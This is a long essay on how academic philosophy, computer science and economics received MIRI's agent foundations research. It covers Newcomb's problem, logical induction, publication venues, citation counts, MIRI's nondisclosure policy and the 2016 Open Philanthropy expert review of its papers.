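# How academic philosophy, computer science and economics have received agent foundations research

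## What agent foundations is and which academic fields it touches

Agent foundations is research on what ideal reasoning, choice and goal-pursuit are, intended to help make advanced AI safe. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. Researchers in the area work with definitions, theorems and thought experiments, and rarely with trained AI systems. Much of the work began outside universities, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and much of it first appeared in technical reports and on web forums. Before MIRI existed, philosophers, economists and computer scientists had spent decades on questions closely related to nearly all of those in agent foundations, so there were people in universities who could judge, use or ignore the new answers.

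*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the agenda that gave the field its name, uses an analogy with chess to explain why the work is so abstract. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described what Poe had missed, an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer without the idea of it cannot say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general before anyone built a machine smarter than its makers. They grant that application has often come before theory, but claim that this order is too risky where mistakes can kill people.

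### The main questions and the fields that already had them

One question in agent foundations is how a reasoner with limited computing power should form beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that has one input chute, two output chutes and a complicated machine inside that carries a ball to one exit or the other. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain where the ball will come out, and probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty well. Someone who has the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path is also uncertain, but standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth, including every consequence of the blueprint. Almost all practical reasoning is done under the second kind of uncertainty. The question belongs to formal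 epistemology (the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief using logic and probability), mathematical logic and theoretical computer science. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, and they name the computer scientist Joseph Halpern among those who continued it.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, is the standard test case for what an agent should choose when someone else can predict the choice. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and already holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, or nothing if it expected the chooser to take both. The chooser knows all this and then decides whether to take only the opaque box or both.

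| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that would bring about the best expected results. The chooser can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so CDT recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that is the best evidence of good results. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the chooser makes. Then one-boxers can expect *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers can expect $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking one box when *p* exceeds 0.5005. MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"* describes the debate between the two theories as an impasse and offers a third theory, which also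 recommends taking one box.

A human predictor that accurate is fictional, but anyone with a program's code can copy the program or run it in advance. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a deterministic program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Causal reasoning recommends defection, even though the two copies cannot choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a plain mistake, but a defender of CDT would deny that it is one. They credit the philosophers Richard Jeffrey, David Lewis and James Joyce and the computer scientist Judea Pearl with earlier work on the general problem, but hold that none of this work specifies what would have happened if a deterministic program had done something it does not do.

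With two players, the question also belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that game theory "informs, but does not define" their research. That somewhat understates the overlap, because the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had already developed "program equilibrium", an equilibrium among players who submit programs that can read one another's code.

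In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces to this line of thought both much of modern economic theory and AI's standard of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent so far as its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it likes better, three swaps bring it back to where it started, three cents poorer. Microeconomic theorists and decision theorists have argued about the axioms since they first appeared, and the safety community is also divided. The Alignment Forum's page *Agent foundations* lists as an open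 question whether a sensible theory could relax them, perhaps requiring only that nobody can lock the agent into a sure loss.

The last question, known as the problem of embedded agency, is how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a video-game player, who stands outside the game and acts on it only through a controller, with a robot that is smaller than its environment and made of the same parts. Theoretical computer science had a well-developed account of agents that stand outside their environment in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. Economists had studied a problem related to one part of this question. An agent that builds a smarter successor faces what they call a principal–agent problem, the difficulty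 of getting someone with better information and perhaps different aims to act on one's behalf.

### From the Singularity Institute to a loose field

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded it, the institute spent several years mainly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations, as MIRI (2013) explained when announcing the change the following January.

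MIRI also changed direction when it took its new name. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and shift its research toward mathematics, partly because it expected academics to be more receptive to mathematics. It reasoned that strategic writing about AI risk "often fails to get much academic traction" because it tends to be interdisciplinary and speculative, and depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share. A mathematician with the right background can work on a crisply stated problem without caring about AI risk. MIRI ranked mathematics above philosophy for the same reason, and hoped in time to turn its philosophy problems into mathematical ones. As evidence, it offered an anecdote about a draft result posted on its blog, which the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read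 and commented on within hours. A few blog comments are weak evidence of lasting interest.

The field relied mainly on small workshops. The first, in November 2012, had four participants, whom MIRI (2013) lists as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. The workshop produced a new probabilistic logic that partly avoids the limit set by Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

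Two years later came the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented with six supporting papers. Besides decision theory, logical uncertainty and realistic world-models, it covered corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction), value learning, and "Vingean reflection", which is the question of how an agent can have justified trust in a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that were, among other things, "uncrowded". They left out program verification, important as they thought it, because an active community was already working on it. This probably made some difference to how academics received the agenda, since a deliberately uncrowded question has fewer specialists waiting for an answer. (Decision theory was hardly uncrowded. There the case for inclusion was that the crowd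 had not answered MIRI's version of the question.)

In July 2016 MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take about half of MIRI's researchers' time (MIRI, *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*, 2016). Demski and Garrabrant later grouped most of the original problems under the heading of embedded agency and added one, the danger that parts of an agent will work against the whole.

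Since then the label has spread well beyond MIRI. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Ammann (2023) say they mean something broader than "old-school MIRI-type Agent Foundations" and ask whether the name is cursed. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* adds the question of how abstraction works. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names eight people under the heading, among them Abram Demski and Alex Altair, and lists several closely related agendas separately, such as Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Its compilers are not specialists and spent about two hours on each entry, so the list is only a rough guide to who is active. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited about 35 people to Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 for the third meeting of a small conference series. The program included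 causality, learning theory and bounded optimality as well as decision theory and logical induction.

### How academic fields accept work

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI "is not a part of mainstream academia" and that its work does not always fall within any one subfield, so few people have the right background to judge it. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) says he is trying to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost exclusively through mathematics, and finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help. A reply to the post objects that a theory of agency can be tested against humans and current AI models, and that one that explains nothing about either is unlikely to hold for future systems. Either way, such work is hard to referee, because a mathematician may find the theorem too easy to be interesting and a machine-learning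 reviewer may look for experiments and find none.

The fields also differ in how they publish research. Philosophers publish mainly in journals and submit a paper to one journal at a time. The editor rejects many papers without review and sends the rest to anonymous referees, who expect close engagement with the existing literature and usually want changes even when they like the paper. The leading journals reject most submissions, and a paper that several of them reject in succession can take years to appear. In most of computer science, the main outlet is the yearly conference, which has a fixed deadline, reviews within months, and proceedings that count as full publication. Reviewers look for a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment, and an author whose paper is rejected can submit it to the next conference. Economists circulate working papers and present them at seminars for a long time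 before a journal accepts them, often after several rounds of revision. Referees in economic theory want proofs and a model that readers can compare with existing ones.

A forum post does not go through peer review. The author publishes it the same day, readers reply within hours, and the argument may continue through comments and follow-up posts without anyone writing a final version. Preprint servers check that a submission looks like a research paper, but they do not referee it. Both routes are fast and let people work on questions that no journal has a category for. But a scholar who comes across the work later has to find the pieces, guess which version is current, and judge the quality without a referee's help. When MIRI picked out five of its recent results for Open Philanthropy in 2016, one had appeared in the proceedings of a conference on theorem proving, two were preprints, one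 was an unpublished draft, and nobody had yet written up the fifth.

The number of journal papers is therefore a poor measure of how these fields have received the research. Work may be missing from journals because referees rejected it or because nobody submitted it.

### Four grades of uptake

Uptake is the use of an idea by scholars outside the safety community, and it has four grades. *Published* means that an academic journal, conference or press accepted the work after its own review. *Cited* means that outside scholars mention the work, if only in one line of a literature survey. *Built on* means that they use a definition, model or theorem from it to get their own results. *Argued against* means that they give reasons for rejecting it.

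A paper can reach one of these grades without reaching the others. A conference paper can pass review and find no outside readers, while a philosopher can write a detailed rebuttal of a preprint that no journal has accepted. Such a rebuttal is usually better evidence of attention than a passing citation, because it takes far more work to write. Publication alone can also be fairly weak evidence of outside opinion. MIRI's agenda was due to appear as a chapter in a Springer anthology, but the editors of such volumes often invite their contributors, so a chapter is weaker evidence than an article that anonymous referees could have rejected.

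It is also not always clear who counts as an outsider. Christiano was at a university when he attended MIRI's first workshop. Hutter developed his AIXI model more than a decade before MIRI turned to mathematics. He later co-wrote a paper with Cole Wyeth on how such models fail when the agent is embedded in its environment, and Arb Research lists that paper as agent foundations work. An author's affiliation is little help in cases like these. It is more useful to ask whether the person came to the idea from an academic problem of their own or from a prior concern with AI safety.

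## What was published, where, and who cites it

Most of the main papers in agent foundations appeared between 2014 and 2020, often in more than one version. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gave a method of assigning changing probabilities to mathematical statements. The same five authors published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in 2017. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Its two main papers are *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a long exposition by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a shorter defense by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

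Other papers are about agents that must reason about one another. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 preprint by Bárász, Christiano and four others, is about programs that read each other's code. Its authors include all four participants in MIRI's first workshop. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) extends the approach to programs with limited time and memory. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, is one of several papers on reflective oracles. These are idealized devices that answer questions about programs, which may themselves consult the device. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that must decide whether to let a person turn it off.

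| Work | First public version | Academic venue | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, the agent foundations agenda | 2014, technical report | Chapter in a Springer anthology | MIRI |
| Bárász and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation* | 2014, preprint | Workshop at the AI conference AAAI, 2014 | MIRI and participants in its workshops |
| Critch, on Löb's theorem | February 2016, preprint | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, online April 2019 | MIRI |
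| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, *Grain of Truth* | 2016 | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016 | Australian National University; MIRI |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Logical Induction* | September 2016, preprint | None for the full paper | MIRI |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, short version | 2017 | Proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, 2017 | MIRI |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | November 2016, preprint | International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI), main track, 2017 | UC Berkeley; OpenAI; International Computer Science Institute |
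| Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus* | 2017, workshop paper | *Journal of Philosophy*, May 2020 | Rutgers and Illinois; MIRI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory* | October 2017, preprint | None | MIRI |
| Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* | Late 2018, online posts | None; preprint in 2019 | MIRI |

Three of the best-known works on this list, the full version of *Logical Induction*, *Functional Decision Theory* and *Embedded Agency*, remained preprints, and every author on them gave MIRI as an affiliation. A philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory*. The computer-science papers mostly appeared at workshops and conferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, none of whom worked at MIRI, presented their paper at an AAAI workshop in February 2017 and in the main track of a leading AI conference the same year. Research on causal influence diagrams,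 which are graphs of an agent's decisions, chance events and utilities, has also appeared mostly at AI conferences.

Only two of the works in the table reached journals, each after about three years. Levinstein has continued to publish on decision theory in *Mind* and other philosophy journals, according to his *Recent Publications* page at the University of Illinois. MIRI's researchers did not always need an academic co-author to get into a journal, since Critch published one of the two articles alone in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, with MIRI as his only affiliation.

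### What the citation counts are worth

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, listed 183 citations for the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in a copy dated April 5, 2026, and marked four of them as "influential". The site doesn't name its citation index, but the academic search engine Semantic Scholar uses the same label, so the figures probably come from there. Semantic Scholar applies the label automatically, using evidence such as how often a paper refers to the work it cites. If the label is even roughly right, about 2% of the citing papers make heavy use of the off-switch game and most of the others mention it in passing. In the terms introduced above, most would have "cited" the paper without having "built on" it. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the site also wrongly lists Milli as a co-author of the paper.

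SciSpace, another index, gives undated totals for each author. Critch has 291 citations over 34 papers, Soares 212 over 15, Garrabrant 194 over 25 and Demski 161 over 16. These totals cover everything the index attributes to a person, so they don't show how often any single work is cited. An author's total is an upper limit for each of their papers only if the index lists all of those papers under their name. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Logical Induction* with four others, has a total of 21, so either the paper has at most 21 citations in SciSpace or, more likely, the index has left it off his record. SciSpace also splits one MIRI researcher into two people, Benja Fallenstein with 93 citations and Benya Fallenstein with 56.

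Multiple versions of a paper also make citation counts less reliable. Critch's reference list has separate entries for *Robust Cooperation* and for the workshop paper that the same six people drew from it, so his article adds two citations for much the same result. His own paper appeared in the journal under a different title from its 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and an index that fails to match the two titles will split the citations between them. Comparing counts across fields is also risky, since philosophers generally write fewer papers than machine-learning researchers and a good philosophy article can have a modest count.

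Some attention to this research never becomes a citation. Within weeks of the preprint on logical induction, a mathematics blog published a long explanation of it, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), although some of the early bloggers already had ties to MIRI. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his criticism of FDT, *On Functional Decision Theory*, on his own website. Influences on the research itself can also be hard to trace through citations. In the journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that FDT grew out of "(largely unpublished) dialogue between a number of collaborators".

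Neither SciSpace nor Longterm Wiki separates citations by safety researchers from citations by other scholars. Someone would have to sort the citing papers by hand, and the result would depend heavily on the sorting rule. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected that the original analysis treated the human as an irrational player, and they reworked it as a full game. They worked at Linköping University and the Australian National University, so the paper counts as outside uptake if sorted by affiliation, but one of them, Tom Everitt, specialized in AI safety, so it may belong inside the field if sorted by motive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a preprint listed under economic theory that compares functional decision theory (FDT) with its two older rivals, looks more like outside use, though the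 listing doesn't show what first drew the author to FDT.

### MIRI's choices about publication

For several years after it turned to mathematics, MIRI wrote some of its papers for academic readers. It presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at the 2017 Formal Epistemology Workshop, a conference for philosophers and others who work on belief and decision, and the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version by November 2019. MIRI's staff also wanted more papers at conferences such as UAI, but they saw little sense in recreating, at a nonprofit, the pressure to publish that universities put on researchers.

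By late 2018, MIRI's leadership had largely lost interest in persuading outsiders. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI aimed to make research progress on alignment and that this "really genuinely" did not mean outreach. He thought outreach could be valuable, but believed that most work motivated by AI safety was already outreach and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the core problems.

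Soares called the goal of that research "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. On this view, logical induction mattered because it supplied a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. It did not matter whether machine-learning researchers used the algorithm. Soares complained that no AI venue would take a paper whose main claim was that its authors had become a little less confused, partly because such results tend to look obvious once stated. He also admitted that his own papers for academic readers had poorly explained what had confused him.

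The same post announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall.

One reason Soares gave was that he wanted to move quickly, and writing for a wide audience took time away from research. He also thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations that other people could use.

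Another reason was that ideas about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which ideas would, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory will not classify a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should spread ideas of the first kind as widely as possible, but that wide release of the second kind might do harm. Because the two were so hard to tell apart, he favored delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He granted that the worry matters less if advanced AI is already close, because there would be little time for anyone to turn the ideas into new capabilities.

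Soares reported that the worry had also led researchers, himself included, to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Researchers said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they discussed would be shared outside. This evidence is MIRI's own account of its staff's impressions, so it only weakly supports the claim that secrecy would speed up the research as a whole.

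Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and to show donors what they were paying for, and it would get less feedback from scholars elsewhere. He conceded that the longer MIRI held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate the work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was mildly positive. He told Axios that the step would at least generate data on what happens when an AI research organization withholds its results (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

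It is tempting to blame the policy for the shortage of later papers, but the timing doesn't fit very well. SciSpace lists seven MIRI papers for 2015, seven for 2016, five for 2017 and one for 2018, and Soares announced the policy only in late November 2018. MIRI had also begun other research by then. According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, it was exploring new directions while continuing with agent foundations, and Soares mentioned in 2018 that he no longer put much time into writing papers. (SciSpace's yearly figures have gaps of their own. The index lists nothing for 2019, the year in which Critch's article came out under MIRI's name.)

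MIRI kept publishing work on agent foundations under its secrecy policy. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside *Embedded Agency* and new posts on decision theory. In its fundraising post that season, MIRI listed further public results in the area and called them "relatively small" compared with papers it expected to release later. The secrecy applied most clearly to MIRI's newer research, which involved building software to test ideas about alignment and looking for more transparent foundations for optimization.

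Technical research is no longer MIRI's main activity. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift to policy and public outreach, which Soares had said in 2018 was better left to others. One supportive reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical ability could make the change. Researchers outside MIRI, such as those at Iliad's conference, now do most of the work on agent foundations.

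## The 2016 expert review of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists to review some of MIRI's recent work. Most of them were unimpressed. Their reviews are better evidence than citation counts of what experts think of a paper after reading it closely. Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews, and Soares answered them point by point.

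### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. These outside reviewers judged the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. Only the advisers had to say whether the work would make advanced AI safer. Daniel Dewey,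 the program officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Two outside reviewers read each of three papers: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*. Only one read *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, on logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains all five outside reviews of the three finished papers and four of the advisers'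 reviews. The reviews of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction remain private.

### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was a clear exception, and the reviewers who read Kosoy's draft disagreed about it.

Fallenstein and Kumar were interested in software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. If the new version will do the same with its own successor, the old version has to trust proofs it has not yet seen. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this hard, because a sufficiently rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution allows a limited number of generations. If we assume that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist, each nested in the next, a system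 can trust *n* layers of successors, using up one set per layer. They implemented this in HOL, an established logic for computer-checked proofs.

The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. Soares agreed, and said a follow-up project led by Kumar was going slowly.

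Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much the reviewed work amounted to. They compared it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. The comparison was unflattering because the four written papers had seven authors in total.

The advisers also doubted the work would be useful. They generally did not think solving the problems in MIRI's agenda was crucial for reducing risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about usefulness "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought versions of the research could have significant value.

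Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the quality of the papers, so the size of the grant is a poor measure of what the computer scientists thought of them. Those reasons were that MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values, that it might draw more technical people into the field, that its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review, and that the reviewers might be wrong.

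### Specific complaints and Soares's replies

*Inductive Coherence* sets a standard for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise those probabilities as they run. The probability of each statement must settle to a fixed value, and the probabilities must also settle along infinite sequences of statements in which each implies the next. One outside reviewer, who was working on a related topic, asked why anyone should care about such sequences and saw no reason why real decision-makers' estimates should behave this way. The reviewer also noted that the paper's algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that someone who stopped it early could not tell how close its estimate was to the final value.

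In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) responded to the first reviewer's remark that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". He did not address that reviewer's question about sequences. He wrote that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the field's established methods, hoping that some deep problems would turn out to be fairly easy. A second reviewer had complained about running time, and Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress because existing theories of ideal induction cannot be computed. This is a reasonable answer about speed, but a slow ideal is useful only if it is the right ideal, which the first reviewer had doubted.

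*Asymptotic Convergence* is about a forecaster who learns outcomes only after delays that can grow without limit, as happens when someone predicts the results of longer and longer computations. One outside reviewer listed a body of work on learning with delayed feedback, some of which MIRI's researchers had missed, and said they had also misdescribed a 2013 paper they cited. The reviewer asked why they had not tried the standard method in the area, which averages several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records.

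Soares conceded that the paper's notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". But he said the standard method fails on an example in the paper. Outcomes come in longer and longer runs, one toss of a fair coin decides each run, and the forecaster sees the results only when the run is over. After a long run of heads, the standard method predicts heads with near certainty, although a new toss decides the next run. Soares seems to have had the stronger argument on this point.

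Soares did less well on the proofs. The same reviewer found several problems in a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and wrote that the paper did not establish its results, though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares called the proof "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

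The advisers' complaints were mostly about the papers' significance for AI safety. One adviser thought *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than most safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful, so Gödel's theorems would not be much of an obstacle. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate an ideal that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. He suspected the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could influence what kind of AI people build first. Experts in theorem proving or online learning have no special authority on either question.

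### What MIRI predicted in advance

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares estimated how likely an outside reviewer was to consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outside reviewer was strongly favorable |
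| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers were critical |

Soares was roughly right about the last two papers, although he had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He was too pessimistic about the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which he expected most reviewers not to understand. That paper was the only one of the four that had already passed review at a specialist conference, and it came with working software. One review is weak evidence, but it suggests that MIRI's work could impress outsiders when it was in a field they recognized.

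MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. In an email that Soares quotes, Yudkowsky argued that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who has not spent years on the problem will think the idea obvious. He thought a difficult proof usually meant that the researchers were still confused. If he was right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against MIRI, because reviewers would have written them even if MIRI had made substantial progress. But trivial ideas look obvious too, and an outsider cannot use Yudkowsky's argument to tell them from deep ones. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the warning but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

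### How much the review can show

The five results were not a fair sample of MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, since Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on some of the older work. These were sensible reasons for a funder, but they helped exclude well-known papers such as *Robust Cooperation*, which Christiano had co-written. None of the five was about decision theory. MIRI had also proposed its paper on the grain of truth problem, which Soares gave a better than 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

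The reviewers also separately assessed two papers that MIRI regarded as one result. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical relations between claims, so that two claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. According to Soares, neither algorithm was very interesting alone. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the simplest ways of achieving the two goals, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

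MIRI thought its logical induction result was more impressive than its older work, but it was still confidential at MIRI's request when Open Philanthropy was recruiting outside reviewers. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of the result and reviewed it themselves. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the grant to August 2016, a month before the preprint appeared.

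In the public discussion that followed, one defender of MIRI objected to the comparison with a graduate student, saying that it measured how hard the theorems were to prove, whereas MIRI's strength was building theories. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright student, left alone for one to three years to work on AI safety, produced what MIRI had. One of the reviewers answered that he and others cared a lot about theory-building, and pointed to the complaints about whether MIRI had chosen the right definitions. The defender largely conceded the point. The published reviews support the reviewer, since the form included questions about both how hard the results would be to reproduce and how much light they shed on good reasoning.

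Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so MIRI received a very sympathetic hearing. Soares accepted part of the blame for the result. He said he had assumed Dewey understood his explanations until a written summary, halfway through the process, revealed many misunderstandings.

The review is fairly good evidence that computer scientists who read MIRI's early papers on logical uncertainty found them unexciting. It shows much less about agent foundations as a whole, and nobody asked a philosopher or an economist to review the papers.

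### Dewey's 2017 assessment and the larger grant

Dewey published his own assessment of the research in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. He gave about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

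He also counted the small number of advocates among AI researchers as evidence against the work. He thought MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual style explained only part of the researchers' lack of interest. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised some of them, and AI researchers had readily taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility.

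Dewey made an exception for decision theory. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI had made a very significant advance there, mainly because he had talked with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously. Few other philosophers advocated the work, and in this case he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. Without those conversations, the same lack of interest would have counted against MIRI's decision theory as well.

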